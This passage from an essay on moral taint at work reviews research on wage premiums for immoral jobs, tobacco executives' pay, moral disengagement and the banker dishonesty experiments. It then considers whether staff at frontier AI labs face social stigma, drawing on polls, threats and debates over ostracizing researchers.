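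The code does not persuade everyone, and Ashforth and Kreiner expect taint to diminish even a prestigious job. It is also unclear how much of the lawyers' protection comes from the code and how much from money. A public defender on a modest government salary follows the same rules as an expensive private lawyer. If both felt equally secure in their work, the code would probably account for most of the protection. But the public defender also has an advantage the banker lacked, because hardly anyone could accuse her of doing the job for the money.

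In medicine, prestige seems to protect workers better from physical taint than from moral taint. Few people think less of a surgeon for wearing a bloodstained gown. A doctor who performs abortions may have similar training and the same title, but her opponents object to the procedure itself, however skilled she is. In 2009, an anti-abortion extremist murdered George Tiller, a Kansas physician who performed abortions, at his church. Most abortion providers are still proud of their work, but a doctor's status may not be the cause, since nurses and other staff in less prestigious jobs also have reasons for pride.

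### A higher wage for immoral work

Pay can contribute to prestige, but it can also compensate workers for a job's bad reputation. In 1776, Adam Smith attributed the "exorbitant rewards" of opera singers and dancers to the disrepute of their professions. He argued that if the public lost its prejudice, more people would seek this work and the pay would fall.

In *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) asked people how immoral various industries were and compared the ratings with Swiss wages from 2010 to 2016. Industries rated one standard deviation more immoral paid between 7% and 15% more, depending on which industries the researchers included and who rated them, after accounting for workers' age, experience, managerial duties and other factors. But tobacco and weapons companies differ from other employers in many other ways, so the researchers also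 created labor markets in a laboratory.

In the first experiment, 240 participants played a game in which they could lie about a die roll to earn more, at the expense of another player and a UNICEF malaria fund. About 27% lied for their own gain. The participants then competed in groups of six for work as advisers. In some groups, advisers could earn money by giving honest advice. In the others, the job was to recommend the one option out of ten that would cost the client and UNICEF money, and to say that it would save the most children.

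The dishonest job paid about 2.6 Swiss francs more per round than the honest one, whose wage settled at around 2.9 francs. Participants who had lied in the game offered to do the dishonest job 91% of the time, compared with 62% for the rest. The two groups behaved alike when the job was honest.

In the second experiment, which had 354 participants, the replaceability argument was true. The harmful job was to choose a false statement about gun deaths to show to Americans and move donations from a gun-safety group to the National Rifle Association. If too few people wanted the work, a computer did it, so refusing could not reduce the number of jobs done. A human worker could also give up 0.2 francs to move less money, which the computer never did, so anyone who cared only about the result had a good reason to take the job.

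The more honest participants still offered to do the harmful job less often, 79% of the time compared with 97% for those who had lied. In the last five rounds, the harmful job paid about 1.6 times as much as a matching job that moved donations the other way. One participant left and gave up substantial earnings, knowing that this would not change the donations. Many people apparently don't want to do harm themselves, even if someone or something else will do it instead. That explains why the replaceability argument often fails to reassure people, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. When a person refused, the computer may have moved more money than she would have.

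Schneider and his colleagues were surprised that workers in the harmful job paid to limit the damage about 34% of the time, while those in the beneficial job paid to do extra good only 17% of the time. Higher wages may have made it easier for workers in the harmful job to afford this, or they may have wanted to make up for what they were doing. Either way, workers in a job that attracts less scrupulous people do not always behave worse.

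### Compensation or selection?

A wage premium can pay people for doing something they dislike, or it can go to people who never disliked it. In the model that Schneider and colleagues use, a worker accepts a job if

w − c − θI ≥ u

Here w is the wage, c is the effort the job takes, I is how immoral people think the job is, θ is how much this worker minds immoral work, and u is what she could get elsewhere. The term θI is the extra pay she needs to accept the taint.

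Suppose ten equally good accountants could each earn $80,000 at a furniture company. A cigarette company needs four of them and must pay all four the same salary.

| Accountant | Extra pay needed | Hired at $88,000? | Gain above what was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | $0 | Yes | $8,000 each |
| Carla | $4,000 | Yes | $4,000 |
| Dev | $8,000 | Yes | $0 |
| Erik | $12,000 | No | |
| Fay | $20,000 | No | |
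| Gus | $30,000 | No | |
| Hana, Ivo and Jo | Would refuse at any salary | No | |

The company has to offer $88,000 to hire Dev, for whom the extra $8,000 exactly offsets the taint. Ann and Ben receive the same $8,000 even though the taint does not bother them. The four would have accepted an average of $3,000 extra, so the premium greatly overstates how much the staff mind the work. If the company needed only two accountants, it could hire Ann and Ben at the ordinary salary and pay no premium.

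Most people with strong objections never joined, so a researcher who interviewed these four might find them fairly content even if good pay had not eased their consciences. The job can also change people after they join, as an experiment on bankers' honesty suggests, so a survey of current staff cannot separate selection from the effects of the work.

The model also doesn't explain why Ann needs no extra pay. She may not care whether cigarettes harm people, or she may have thought about it and decided that adults are entitled to smoke. Many Livermore scientists would have asked for no extra pay because they believed that their weapons prevented war. Under experimental conditions, the harm was plain and the researchers had a separate measure of dishonesty, so they could tell that less scrupulous people were more willing to do the work. Real industries can also attract people who sincerely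 disagree with the industry's critics, and some of those people may be right.

Schneider and his colleagues have some evidence of selection in real careers. Before the first experiment, participants rated how willing they would be to work for 26 well-known companies and in 20 industries. Those who later lied in the game were more willing than the others to work in places that outsiders considered immoral. Participants were rating possible future jobs, and pay might change their answers.

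### What tobacco executives earn

Executives are a good test because they have both high pay and prestige. Novak and Bilinski (2018), in *Social stigma and executive compensation*, studied large American companies from 1992 to 2012. Executives in tobacco, alcohol and gambling earned a premium equal to about 24% of average executive pay, after the researchers accounted for factors such as company size, performance and governance. The premium was $279,000 a year in 1982–84 prices, or about $640,000 in 2012 dollars. It was more than three times as large in tobacco as in alcohol or gambling. Companies that improved their image through charity and community programs paid a smaller premium.

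These executives' careers also seem to have suffered. The chief executives held 14% fewer seats on other companies' boards than chief executives in other industries, and those in tobacco held 35% fewer. For executives who left one of the three industries, the odds of finding a new job within five years were 68% lower. If stigma is the reason, prestige did not protect them even among other business leaders. However, some who left may have had skills of little use elsewhere, or enough money to stop looking for work.

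Novak and Bilinski tried to rule out such explanations. They found, for instance, that executive pay at companies that made or sold weapons rose after the 2007 mass shooting at Virginia Tech, and they attribute the rise to greater stigma. But their sample included military suppliers, and the United States was fighting wars in Iraq and Afghanistan at the time, so higher demand for weapons could also have raised pay.

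In *Are there any negative career consequences for executives and directors*, by contrast, Osiichuk (2022) examined public companies in 21 European Union countries and found no significant pay premium in the same three industries. Directors there held about as many outside positions as directors elsewhere. Tobacco companies were more likely to promise executives a large payment if they lost their jobs, which might be another form of compensation. Osiichuk notes that many Europeans see these products every day and tolerate them. The stigma may therefore be weaker in Europe, or companies there may find enough people like Ann and Ben.

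Chen, Shen and Wang (2023) found that managers in alcohol, gambling and tobacco earned more than their peers and that their pay rose faster when the company did well. These managers therefore stand to lose more pay from any measure that protects customers by reducing sales.

### Where prestige helps

Prestige seems to protect workers when it rests on something their critics also respect. Most people who dislike a defense lawyer's client would still want a lawyer if the police arrested them, and most people value a surgeon's skill. Bankers, by contrast, owed much of their prestige to their pay, which was one of the main things their critics objected to. In all of these jobs, prestige probably does more to make stigma hurt less than to change what outsiders think. This is only an inference from separate cases, because none of this research varies a worker's prestige while keeping the accusation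 the same.

An experiment could test this fairly easily. Researchers could describe someone who knowingly sold a family a loan it couldn't repay, and randomly vary her job title, her salary and the number of other job offers she had turned down. They could ask people how wrong the sale was, how much they blamed her, and whether they would say so to her face. If the status shield lowers outside stigma, people should blame a vice president less than a call-center worker. If having choices increases blame, blame should rise with the number of offers she turned down. If people blamed the vice president just as much but were less willing to tell her, that would support Hochschild's narrower version of the status shield.

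To measure how much moral criticism bothers workers, researchers would have to ask them. A bank's traders and cashiers hear the same criticism of their employer, so researchers could compare how much it troubles each group, including those who later leave. The same design would suit AI researchers, who often have high pay and other job offers.

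## Does protecting self-esteem weaken moral perception?

Critics of stigmatized industries often suspect that a comforting story about a job makes its harm harder to see. If a bank's traders are less troubled by criticism than its cashiers, for example, they may also be slower to notice when a customer is about to lose money. But they may notice just as quickly and feel less distressed.

This suspicion combines the claims that taint management protects workers' well-being, reduces their attention to harm, and changes what they do. Any of these could be true without the others. A nurse may feel better after talking to colleagues and treat her patients the same as before. A prison guard may see a colleague mistreating an inmate, feel awful about it and still keep quiet.

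### Does taint management protect well-being?

In the animal-shelter study by Baran and colleagues, 317 of the 499 workers took part in euthanasia. After the researchers accounted for age and sex, taking part explained only 2% to 4% of the differences between workers in burnout, physical complaints, job satisfaction and the study's other outcomes.

The researchers also asked the workers to name the worst regular part of their job. Only 128 of the 317 named euthanasia, while the rest named things like low pay or conflicts with supervisors. Those who named euthanasia had more burnout, more physical complaints and more work-family conflict. Workers who carried out euthanasia more often also had more burnout, but not more physical complaints or work-family conflict. So how workers thought about the task seems to have mattered apart from how often they did it.

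Baran and colleagues suggest that many of the other 189 had used tactics such as reframing to make euthanasia less prominent in their minds. But they did not measure these tactics, and a worker might dwell on euthanasia because she is already burned out.

A 2025 study by Sodiq Babatunde, Ben Fagan and Scott Dust, summarized in the University of Cincinnati's *Job stigma bringing you down?*, found a stronger link between dirty work and exhaustion. It analyzed answers from 234 people in the United States and Britain who considered their work physically, socially or morally dirty. On five-point scales, each extra point of dirtiness went with 0.46 points more emotional exhaustion. Each extra point of exhaustion went with 0.72 points less job satisfaction and 0.31 less satisfaction with life.

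Dirtiness explained about 20% of the differences in exhaustion, far more than in the shelter study. One reason may be that people rated both in the same questionnaire, so exhausted people could have rated everything more negatively.

The link between dirtiness and exhaustion was weaker for people who cared less about what others thought of them. Each additional point of dirtiness was associated with 0.59 more points of exhaustion among those who cared a lot, compared with 0.33 among those who cared little. The researchers' advice is to "shake it off", which is close to what workers do when they discount their critics. But when the researchers analyzed the three kinds of taint separately, this difference was statistically significant only for social taint, and not for the moral taint that arms and tobacco workers face.

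The study also offers less evidence about pride than its publicity might suggest. Fagan told the university that workers' pride should outweigh the sting of other people's judgment, but he and his colleagues did not measure pride. They recruited only people who called their own work dirty, which would have excluded anyone who had defended her job so successfully that she no longer thought of it that way.

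The evidence links stigmatized work to some strain, and the survey of aged-care workers suggests that defending the work may help a little. This evidence doesn't show whether workers who defend their jobs also become less aware of harm.

### How a defense could hide harm

Psychologists have proposed two ways that protecting self-esteem could weaken moral perception. The better known is moral disengagement, Albert Bandura's term for mental steps that stop people from condemning themselves. People normally avoid breaking their own moral standards because they expect to feel guilty. Moral disengagement lets them break standards they still hold without feeling guilty.

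*Family Supportive Leadership and Counterproductive Work Behavior* lists Bandura's eight mechanisms, most of which resemble tactics workers use to manage taint. The missile engineer's and casino dealer's remarks are invented, while the other examples come from the industries and jobs already described.

| Bandura's mechanism | Example | Closest tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | A bomb designer says that his weapons prevent wars | Reframing: infusing value |
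| Euphemistic labeling | Slot-machine designers call long sessions "time on device" | Reframing: denying injury |
| Advantageous comparison | A debt collector says that at least he is not a loan shark | Social weighting |
| Displacement of responsibility | The collector says that the bank decides who gets a call | Reframing: denying responsibility |
| Diffusion of responsibility | A missile engineer says that she designed only one valve | Reframing: denying responsibility |
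| Disregard or distortion of consequences | A cigarette company's manual calls the health risks an open question | Reframing: denying injury |
| Dehumanization | Firefighters use a crude name for homeless callers | No close match |
| Attribution of blame | A casino dealer says that gamblers have only themselves to blame | Reframing: denying the victim |

The resemblance is partly misleading, because Bandura's theory is about conduct that breaks a person's own standards. Calling the bomb designer morally disengaged assumes that he would condemn his work if he looked at it honestly. But if deterrence works, the reason he gives for his work may be a good one.

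The other proposed mechanism is "ethical fading", which Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick described in 2004. A person stops seeing the moral side of a decision and treats it as purely a matter of business or engineering. Tenbrunsel and Messick attributed this to self-deception, helped by euphemisms and by gradual changes that make each new step look much like the last.

A Livermore designer who argued about deterrence was still aware of the moral question. By contrast, IGT's director of responsible gaming said that the company's slot-machine designers did not think about addiction, which sounds like ethical fading. Someone trying to change their minds might tell the slot-machine designers something new by bringing up addicted gamblers, but the Livermore designer would already have an answer to objections about nuclear weapons.

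Refocusing fits ethical fading better than it fits Bandura's list, which does not include it. A worker who talks only about the technical challenge of the job may eventually stop thinking about what the product does, even though she has not excused anything.

### What the measurements can show

Researchers usually measure moral disengagement with a questionnaire. They ask people how far they agree with general excuses, such as the idea that taking something without permission is fine if you are only borrowing it. People who agree more tend to report more misconduct, and *The paradox of moral salience* describes this link as robust.

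The link does not show that excuses cause misconduct. According to *On the Effects of Ethical Climate(s) on Employees’ Behavior*, moral disengagement can come before an act or rationalize it afterwards. Tillman, Gonzalez and colleagues (2018), in *A Multi-Functional View of Moral Disengagement*, argue that people disengage at both points, first to make the act easier and then to relieve guilt and shame when they learn its consequences. Someone who never cared much about honesty may both cheat and agree with excuses for cheating, without either causing the other.

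Measuring people's excuses before they have a chance to cheat would help establish whether the excuses or the cheating came first. Giving an excuse to a random half of the participants would be better still, because the two halves should be equally honest to begin with.

Researchers can measure ethical fading by asking people what kind of decision they think they are making. In experiments published in 1999, Tenbrunsel and Messick asked participants to imagine that they managed factories whose owners had agreed to limit pollution. Participants who faced a weak penalty for breaking the agreement were more likely to see the choice as a business decision, and less likely to cooperate, than those who faced no penalty. Because the researchers controlled the penalty, this is better causal evidence than a correlation. But participants also learned from the penalty what breaking the agreement would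 cost, and none of them were defending their own jobs.

### The bankers and the coins

Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal ran the best-known experiment on whether a job can make people behave worse, published in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (2014). They randomly divided 128 employees of a large international bank into two groups. One group answered seven questions about their work, such as which bank employed them, while the other answered seven questions about unrelated topics, such as how much television they watched.

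Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. They knew beforehand whether heads or tails would win each toss, and each win was worth about $20. They received the money only if they reported at least as many wins as a randomly chosen person from an earlier trial. Nobody could tell whether a particular banker had lied, but a group of honest people should win about half their tosses.

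The bankers who had answered questions about topics such as television reported winning 51.6% of their tosses, which is consistent with honesty. Those who had been thinking about their work reported winning 58.2%. If nobody lied to their own disadvantage, the second group reported about 16% of their losing tosses as wins. Cohn and colleagues concluded that the industry's business culture weakened the norm of honesty.

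They repeated the experiment with 133 employees from other industries and 222 students, and found no significant effect of thinking about work or banking. In the blog post *Bankers are more honest than the rest of us*, Collins (2022) uses the paper's supplementary material to point out that all of these groups reported more wins than the bankers who had not been thinking about their jobs. The table compares these results with those from a later study of bankers in the Asia-Pacific region.

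| Group | Wins reported after unrelated questions | Wins reported after questions about work or banking |
|---|---|---|
| Original bankers | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| Employees in other industries | 59.8% | 55.8% |
| Students | 57.9% | 56.4% |
| Asia-Pacific bankers who knew of such research | 55% | 56% |
| Asia-Pacific bankers who did not | 52% | 53% |

Collins jokes that one could equally conclude that bankers are unusually honest when not thinking about work. He believes neither interpretation and thinks the original result is noise.

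Other critics accepted the numbers but questioned the explanation. According to Collins's summary, *Dishonest or professional behavior?* (Stöckl, 2015) argued that the bankers may have been applying a professional skill, weighing risk against reward in a competition for money.

Vranka and Houdek (2015), in *Many faces of bankers' identity*, also suggested that the questions may have reminded bankers of a stereotype. Members of the public had guessed that bankers would report winning 64% of the time, more than they expected from prison inmates. If bankers cheated because they were acting out that reputation, the stigma made them less honest. However, Cohn and colleagues found that the questions did not change how dishonest bankers expected other bankers to be.

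### The replication and the reply

In *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) ran the same task with 620 commercial bankers in the Asia-Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East. They found some cheating, but no significant increase among those who had been thinking about their work. In the Asia-Pacific sample, the difference was about a tenth of a win in ten tosses, compared with about two-thirds of a win in the original study. That sample should have been large enough to detect an effect as big as the original one.

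The Middle Eastern result is harder to interpret because the researchers could not confirm that their questions had made the bankers think about banking. They checked with word puzzles such as "_ _ oker", which could be completed as "broker", but many of these bankers wrote "cooker", a local word for a stove.

Cohn and colleagues replied that the later study had tested a different sort of bank. *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest* (Ritter, 2019) reports that the original bank did trading and investment banking and had been involved in several prominent legal disputes. Cohn's team also thought that banks with a history of misconduct would have refused to take part. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019) supports this, reporting that Rahwan's team approached 27 institutions, including 14 investment banks, and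 only two commercial banks agreed.

About 30% of the Asia-Pacific bankers also said they knew of such research, which could have made them more careful. But the reminder had no significant effect on the others either.

The reply also said that Cohn and colleagues had never meant to accuse all banks. In their paper, they had blamed "the prevailing business culture in the banking industry", which sounds like a claim about most banks. However, a University of Zurich summary of the study said that the study could not support a conclusion about the whole industry. The summary also reported that the results from 80 employees of other banks did not differ statistically from those at the main bank.

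Two more studies fail to support the broader claim. Maurer used the same design in a small sample of German cooperative banks and did not confirm the result. *Bad bankers no more?* (Huber and Huber, 2020) asked 415 financial professionals to report one of two numbers when telling the truth cost them money. They were more honest when the instructions described a financial or neutral situation than when the instructions were abstract.

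The original result may therefore have been due to chance, or true only of a few troubled banks that would never let researchers back in. It is weak evidence about bankers in general and even weaker evidence about taint management. Cohn and colleagues reminded people of their profession but did not give them a justification for it, so even a perfect replication would not show that defending a job makes people dishonest.

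### When distance helps

Some necessary work would be impossible, or much crueler, if the people doing it were fully affected by it every time. As Baran and colleagues describe it, euthanizing a shelter animal usually takes two people. One holds the animal, strokes it and talks to it soothingly while the other gives the injection, and the animal stops breathing within ten seconds. A worker overcome with grief may frighten the animal or hold it badly, so she can attend to its suffering better if she keeps some distance from her own feelings.

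The same distance could stop her from asking whether the animal had to die. She does not have to ask that while giving the injection, but she or her manager should ask it at some point.

Making workers feel worse may not help them judge their work more clearly either. Psychologists often distinguish guilt, which is about something a person did, from shame, which is about what sort of person they are. Someone who feels guilty can apologize or change, but someone who feels ashamed may have no option but to deny the accusation. If Tillman and colleagues are right that people make excuses to cope with guilt and shame, a harsher accusation could produce more excuses. The tobacco executives who denied under oath that smoking was dangerous had obvious legal motives, but shame may also have made it harder for them to back down.

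Protecting self-esteem can make people more willing to listen. David Sherman, Leif Nelson and Claude Steele reported in 2000 that coffee-drinking women were less resistant to an article linking caffeine to breast cancer if they had first affirmed a value that mattered to them. Being reminded of something else they respected in themselves allowed them to accept bad news about one habit.

If this carries over to work, the way workers protect their self-esteem should strongly affect how clearly they see the moral problems with their jobs. A cigarette salesman who takes pride in being a good father can admit that cigarettes kill people without losing all his self-respect. One whose self-respect depends on cigarettes being harmless has much more to lose by admitting it.

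### Who gets the blame?

Eyal Press objects to focusing so much on the workers. His book *Dirty Work* (2021) covers prison staff, drone operators and slaughterhouse workers, among others. Voters support long prison sentences and shoppers buy cheap meat, but few of them ever see a cellblock or a slaughterhouse. When something terrible happens, the people with the least power tend to get the blame.

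One of Press's main cases concerns a mental-health counselor at a Florida prison. After a prisoner with schizophrenia died in a hot shower where guards had locked him, she said nothing because she was afraid and depended on the guards for her safety. She recognized that what they had done was wrong, and knowing it made her ill. Press uses the term "moral injury" for the distress of taking part in, or failing to stop, something that violates a person's own values. A psychologist who studied only how such workers justify themselves would miss that many of them know what is wrong but cannot safely act on it.

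Press is persuasive about prisons, where the public pays for the work and could vote to change it. His argument applies less well to cigarettes or slot machines, since nobody needs Philip Morris to sell Marlboros on their behalf. It also moves only some of the blame from the worker to the public. A drone operator whose target turns out to be a family has still killed them, even if the voters who approved of the program are guilty too.

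### The study that would settle it

To find out whether defending a job weakens moral perception, researchers would have to vary the defense and measure all three outcomes in the same people. They could recruit new casino attendants and randomly assign them to one of three introductions to the job. One group would hear experienced colleagues justify the work, for instance by saying that most customers gamble without serious problems. Another would get the same amount of friendly support without the justification, and the third would get only the normal training.

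A few months later, the researchers could survey the attendants' well-being and show them recordings of gamblers, some of them known problem gamblers. They would count the problem gamblers each attendant missed and the ordinary customers she wrongly picked out. To measure conduct, they could record how often each attendant alerted a supervisor about a real customer. They would also have to keep tracking attendants who quit.

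The suspicion would be right about this job if the attendants who heard the justifications felt better, missed more problem gamblers and raised the alarm less often, and wrong if they felt better but noticed just as much. The researchers should use only true statements, because teaching staff that nobody gets hurt could harm customers and would test the effect of false information rather than of comfort.

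None of the studies above does all of this. The shelter study did not measure taint management, the Cincinnati study did not measure awareness of harm, and the banking experiments did not vary how people justified their work. According to Bickmeier, nearly all researchers had assigned a taint to an occupation instead of measuring how its workers experienced it, so most earlier research could not have answered the question either.

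### Comforting beliefs can be true

Even a clear result would not show whether any particular justification was correct, because a belief that comforts someone can still be true. For example, a vaccine researcher may take comfort in the correct belief that her work saves lives.

The comfort does make her word weaker evidence. How much someone's opinion should count depends on how likely they would be to say the same thing if it were false. Suppose there is an even chance that a new slot machine is harmless. An employee who badly wants it to be harmless would say so 95% of the time if it were, and 80% of the time if it were not. An independent inspector would also say so 95% of the time if it were harmless, but only 20% of the time if it were not. These numbers are invented, but they show how large the difference can be:

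- After hearing the employee call the machine harmless, the chance that it is harmless rises from 50% to about 54%, because 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54.
- After hearing the inspector say the same thing, it rises to about 83%, because 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.20) ≈ 0.83.

If the employee says the machine is harmful, her statement is much stronger evidence. She would say this 20% of the time if the machine were harmful and only 5% of the time if it weren't, so the chance of harm rises to 80%.

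Critics can have motives too. A campaigner may have built a career on the claim that an industry is dangerous, and former AI lab staff who describe how they once rationalized their work may want to feel that they were right to leave. Their opinions should be discounted in the same way. But this applies only when someone asks to be taken at their word. If the casino employee produces records of what customers lost and could afford, her reasons for wanting the machine to be harmless no longer matter much, because other people can check the figures.

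## Is work at frontier AI labs morally stigmatized?

Taint management can explain what lab staff say about their work only if other people think that work is wrong. An AI researcher who tells her neighbors that her models will help cure diseases may be defending herself against their disapproval, but if they admire her job, she is probably just describing it.

People can dislike AI without disapproving of the companies that make it, and they can disapprove of a company without thinking less of its employees. A man may hate chatbots, distrust OpenAI and still boast about a nephew who works there. If he thinks less of his nephew but never mentions it, the nephew may not feel stigmatized. There is plenty of evidence that Americans dislike AI and a fair amount that they distrust the companies, but much less evidence about employees.

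### What the polls asked

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of randomly selected Americans, all of which found more negative than positive views of AI. The first three rows of the table come from that comparison. The fourth is from an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, reported by Fortune (2026), and the last is from a poll of 2,140 adults in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). The table shortens the questions.

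| Pollster and month in 2026 | Question | Critical answer | Favorable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% more concerned | 9% more excited |
| Quinnipiac, March | Will AI do more harm or more good? | 55% more harm | 34% more good |
| Ipsos, October | Is AI good or bad for society? | 17% extremely bad | 2% extremely good |
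| NBC News, March | Is your view of AI positive or negative? | 46% negative | 26% positive |
| AP-NORC, September | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast | 8% too slowly |

The question's wording affects the results. Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% of respondents chose. When Pew first asked the question in 2021, in slightly different words, concerned respondents outnumbered excited ones by about two to one, compared with more than five to one now.

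In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser concludes that 73% believe there is a risk, which seems right. But people can be somewhat concerned about something they consider very unlikely, so the poll doesn't show how many people expect a catastrophe.

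Americans also worry about more ordinary harms. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. A Minnesota truck driver told them he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock.

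None of these questions mentions the people who work at AI labs. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may blame the president, competition with China or nobody in particular. People can also think an industry does harm without thinking it immoral, as most adults in Connecticut apparently do about gambling. A pollster could measure stigma against workers by asking people how they would feel if their daughter took a job at an AI lab, then asking the same about a hospital, a bank and a cigarette company.

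### Distrust of companies and their leaders

Polls about AI companies are slightly more relevant. Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer* reports that only 15% of Americans in Anthropic's own survey trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. CNBC asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine technology executives to act responsibly on AI. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 69% did not trust Sam Altman of OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at only 35%.

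Some leaders know about this distrust. Common Dreams quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that Americans "always suspect that we are cooking up some new way to screw them over."

Yet some AI companies have good reputations. In the Axios (2026) and Harris Poll ranking of America's 100 most visible companies, Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th. Republicans and Democrats rated Anthropic almost equally, while OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats. But the ratings came only from people who said they were familiar with a company, and many people are not. In a Caltech survey, 74% of Americans had heard of OpenAI, 47% of Anthropic and 15% of xAI. An engineer at one of the less familiar labs may find that people don't recognize her employer's name, much like the Swedish arms communicator who gave strangers an acronym.

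People who distrust an executive don't necessarily distrust his staff. Blame tends to rise with power, so someone who thinks Altman is reckless may still think a junior engineer at OpenAI has a good job.

### Protests and threats

Activists have protested at AI labs' offices. In February 2025, police arrested activists who had locked the front doors of an OpenAI building in San Francisco. Wilkins reports in *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat* that StopAI has held hunger strikes outside several AI companies. These activists want the companies to stop trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, so they object to the labs' central purpose.

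In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after someone allegedly threatened to attack them. StopAI said it feared that one of its cofounders, who had renounced nonviolence, might get a weapon and use it against people at companies like OpenAI. Wilkins notes that it was unclear whether he had made the threat. OpenAI told employees to remove their badges when they left the building and to avoid clothes with the company's logo, to protect them from attack rather than from social discomfort.

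The threats became more serious in 2026. A Wall Street Journal investigation, *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), found that San Francisco police had responded to several threats against Anthropic and OpenAI employees. In April, someone tried to firebomb Altman's house. Prosecutors charged a Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty. Officers found a manifesto that advocated killing AI chief executives and investors.

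Five days after the attack, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that a top executive was "going to be killed". There was no violence, and he was not arrested. The same month, a man who had applied to Anthropic under a false name allegedly posted a gruesome threat against employees' children, as punishment for something he accused the company of stealing. He seems to have had a personal grievance rather than a moral objection to AI.

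Threats are a poor measure of stigma because a handful of people can make all of them. Even judges, whom most people respect, receive threats. But danger may bring lab employees closer together, as it does firefighters, and make it easier for them to dismiss peaceful critics along with violent ones. *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reported in September that the company was building a way to monitor anti-AI activism. The company had an obvious security reason to do so after the events of April, but staff who see activism mainly through a security system may come to regard all activists as a security problem.

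### Should people stigmatize AI researchers?

Some people who think advanced AI could cause human extinction openly want to stigmatize those who build it. During an online debate in 2025, one of them urged others to denounce lab employees, including those who work on safety, as evil and to ostracize them. Under this proposal, critics would later offer to accept employees again if they blew the whistle on their employers and joined the campaign against superintelligence.

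Supporters of stigmatizing work at frontier AI labs argue that people who say a company is gambling with every child's life sound insincere if they then socialize with its engineers as if nothing were wrong. They also argue that friendlier methods have failed. For about a decade, people worried about AI have reasoned with developers and sent sympathetic colleagues to work inside the companies, yet development has sped up. Finally, if high salaries help people ignore their doubts, stigma would counteract this, because companies would have to pay more to hire people who mind being despised.

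Others in the debate shared the fear of extinction and were willing to call the work evil, but they objected to calling a person evil. They thought the accusation would make it harder for him to change his mind gradually, and would be a grave wrong if it proved mistaken. An OpenAI employee who worked on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, said that he took the risk seriously and was open to discussion, but that comparisons with Nazis made him less willing to talk to the people who made them.

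His reaction is only one case, but it fits the idea that harsher accusations produce more excuses. Stigma could also change who does the work without reducing how much of it gets done. In Schneider and his colleagues' experiments on immoral work, more honest participants were more reluctant to take a harmful job. A campaign that drove the most conscientious researchers out of the labs would leave the rest in charge. It would be worthwhile only if so many left, or so few replaced them, that development slowed. Someone violent might also take the word "evil" as permission.

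There is a milder version of the argument within effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has led many people into AI safety. *Please don’t criticize EAs who “sell out” to OpenAI and Anthropic* asks members not to judge or ostracize people who join the labs. One respondent argued that a person's career accounts for most of their effect on the world, so it should affect their standing. The respondent wanted critics to raise their concerns honestly in conversation, without implying that everyone else agreed with them.

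Such critics do not necessarily exempt people who work on safety. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* warns applicants that most safety work at the labs "enables or excuses continued scaling", meaning the training of ever larger models. A safety researcher's parents may therefore think she has the most respectable job at the lab, while her old friends think the job is morally compromised.

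These critics are few, but some are friends, housemates or former colleagues of people at the labs. A researcher may well care more about their opinion than about what strangers say in a poll.

### What computer science students say

If a company's reputation were bad enough, people with a choice would avoid applying to it. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. The survey asked where they had applied and what mattered to them in a job. It then asked how concerned they would be if their work served the military, or if their employer exploited workers, damaged the environment, invaded people's privacy or harmed people's mental health. When respondents had applied to a company whose record conflicted with one of their concerns, the survey pointed out the conflict and asked them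 to explain it.

Students ranked pay as the most important of six considerations, with an average rank of 2.31, and ethics as the least important, at 5.01. About 65% had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Among students who had applied to a company whose practices concerned them, only 55% said learning about those practices made them less likely to apply there. Of those who were not put off, about a fifth said prestige and salary outweighed their concerns. Students also commonly argued that the company would just hire someone else.

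Abdalla and colleagues classified the explanations of 18% of respondents as moral disengagement. One student, for example, wasn't worried about privacy because he thought a company with data on millions of people could hardly do much to someone with nothing to hide. The researchers think such answers show a poor understanding of surveillance. They may be right, but a student who sincerely believes that data collection is harmless isn't excusing something he would otherwise condemn. The 18% probably includes some people who were making excuses and others who honestly disagreed that there was a problem.

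Students also underestimated how many others were concerned about military use of their work. Thirty percent were concerned, but they guessed that only 17% of people in the field were. Many Livermore scientists made the same mistake about their colleagues. People who think few of their colleagues share their doubts have little reason to voice them.

The sample was small, and its volunteers may have been more socially engaged than most students. The survey also provides little evidence about frontier labs. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, but OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the five companies, and no question concerned catastrophic risk from AI. Still, several students wanted a famous technology company on their résumé because of its name, the opposite of what the former Enron manager experienced.

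### Pay, prestige and competition for jobs

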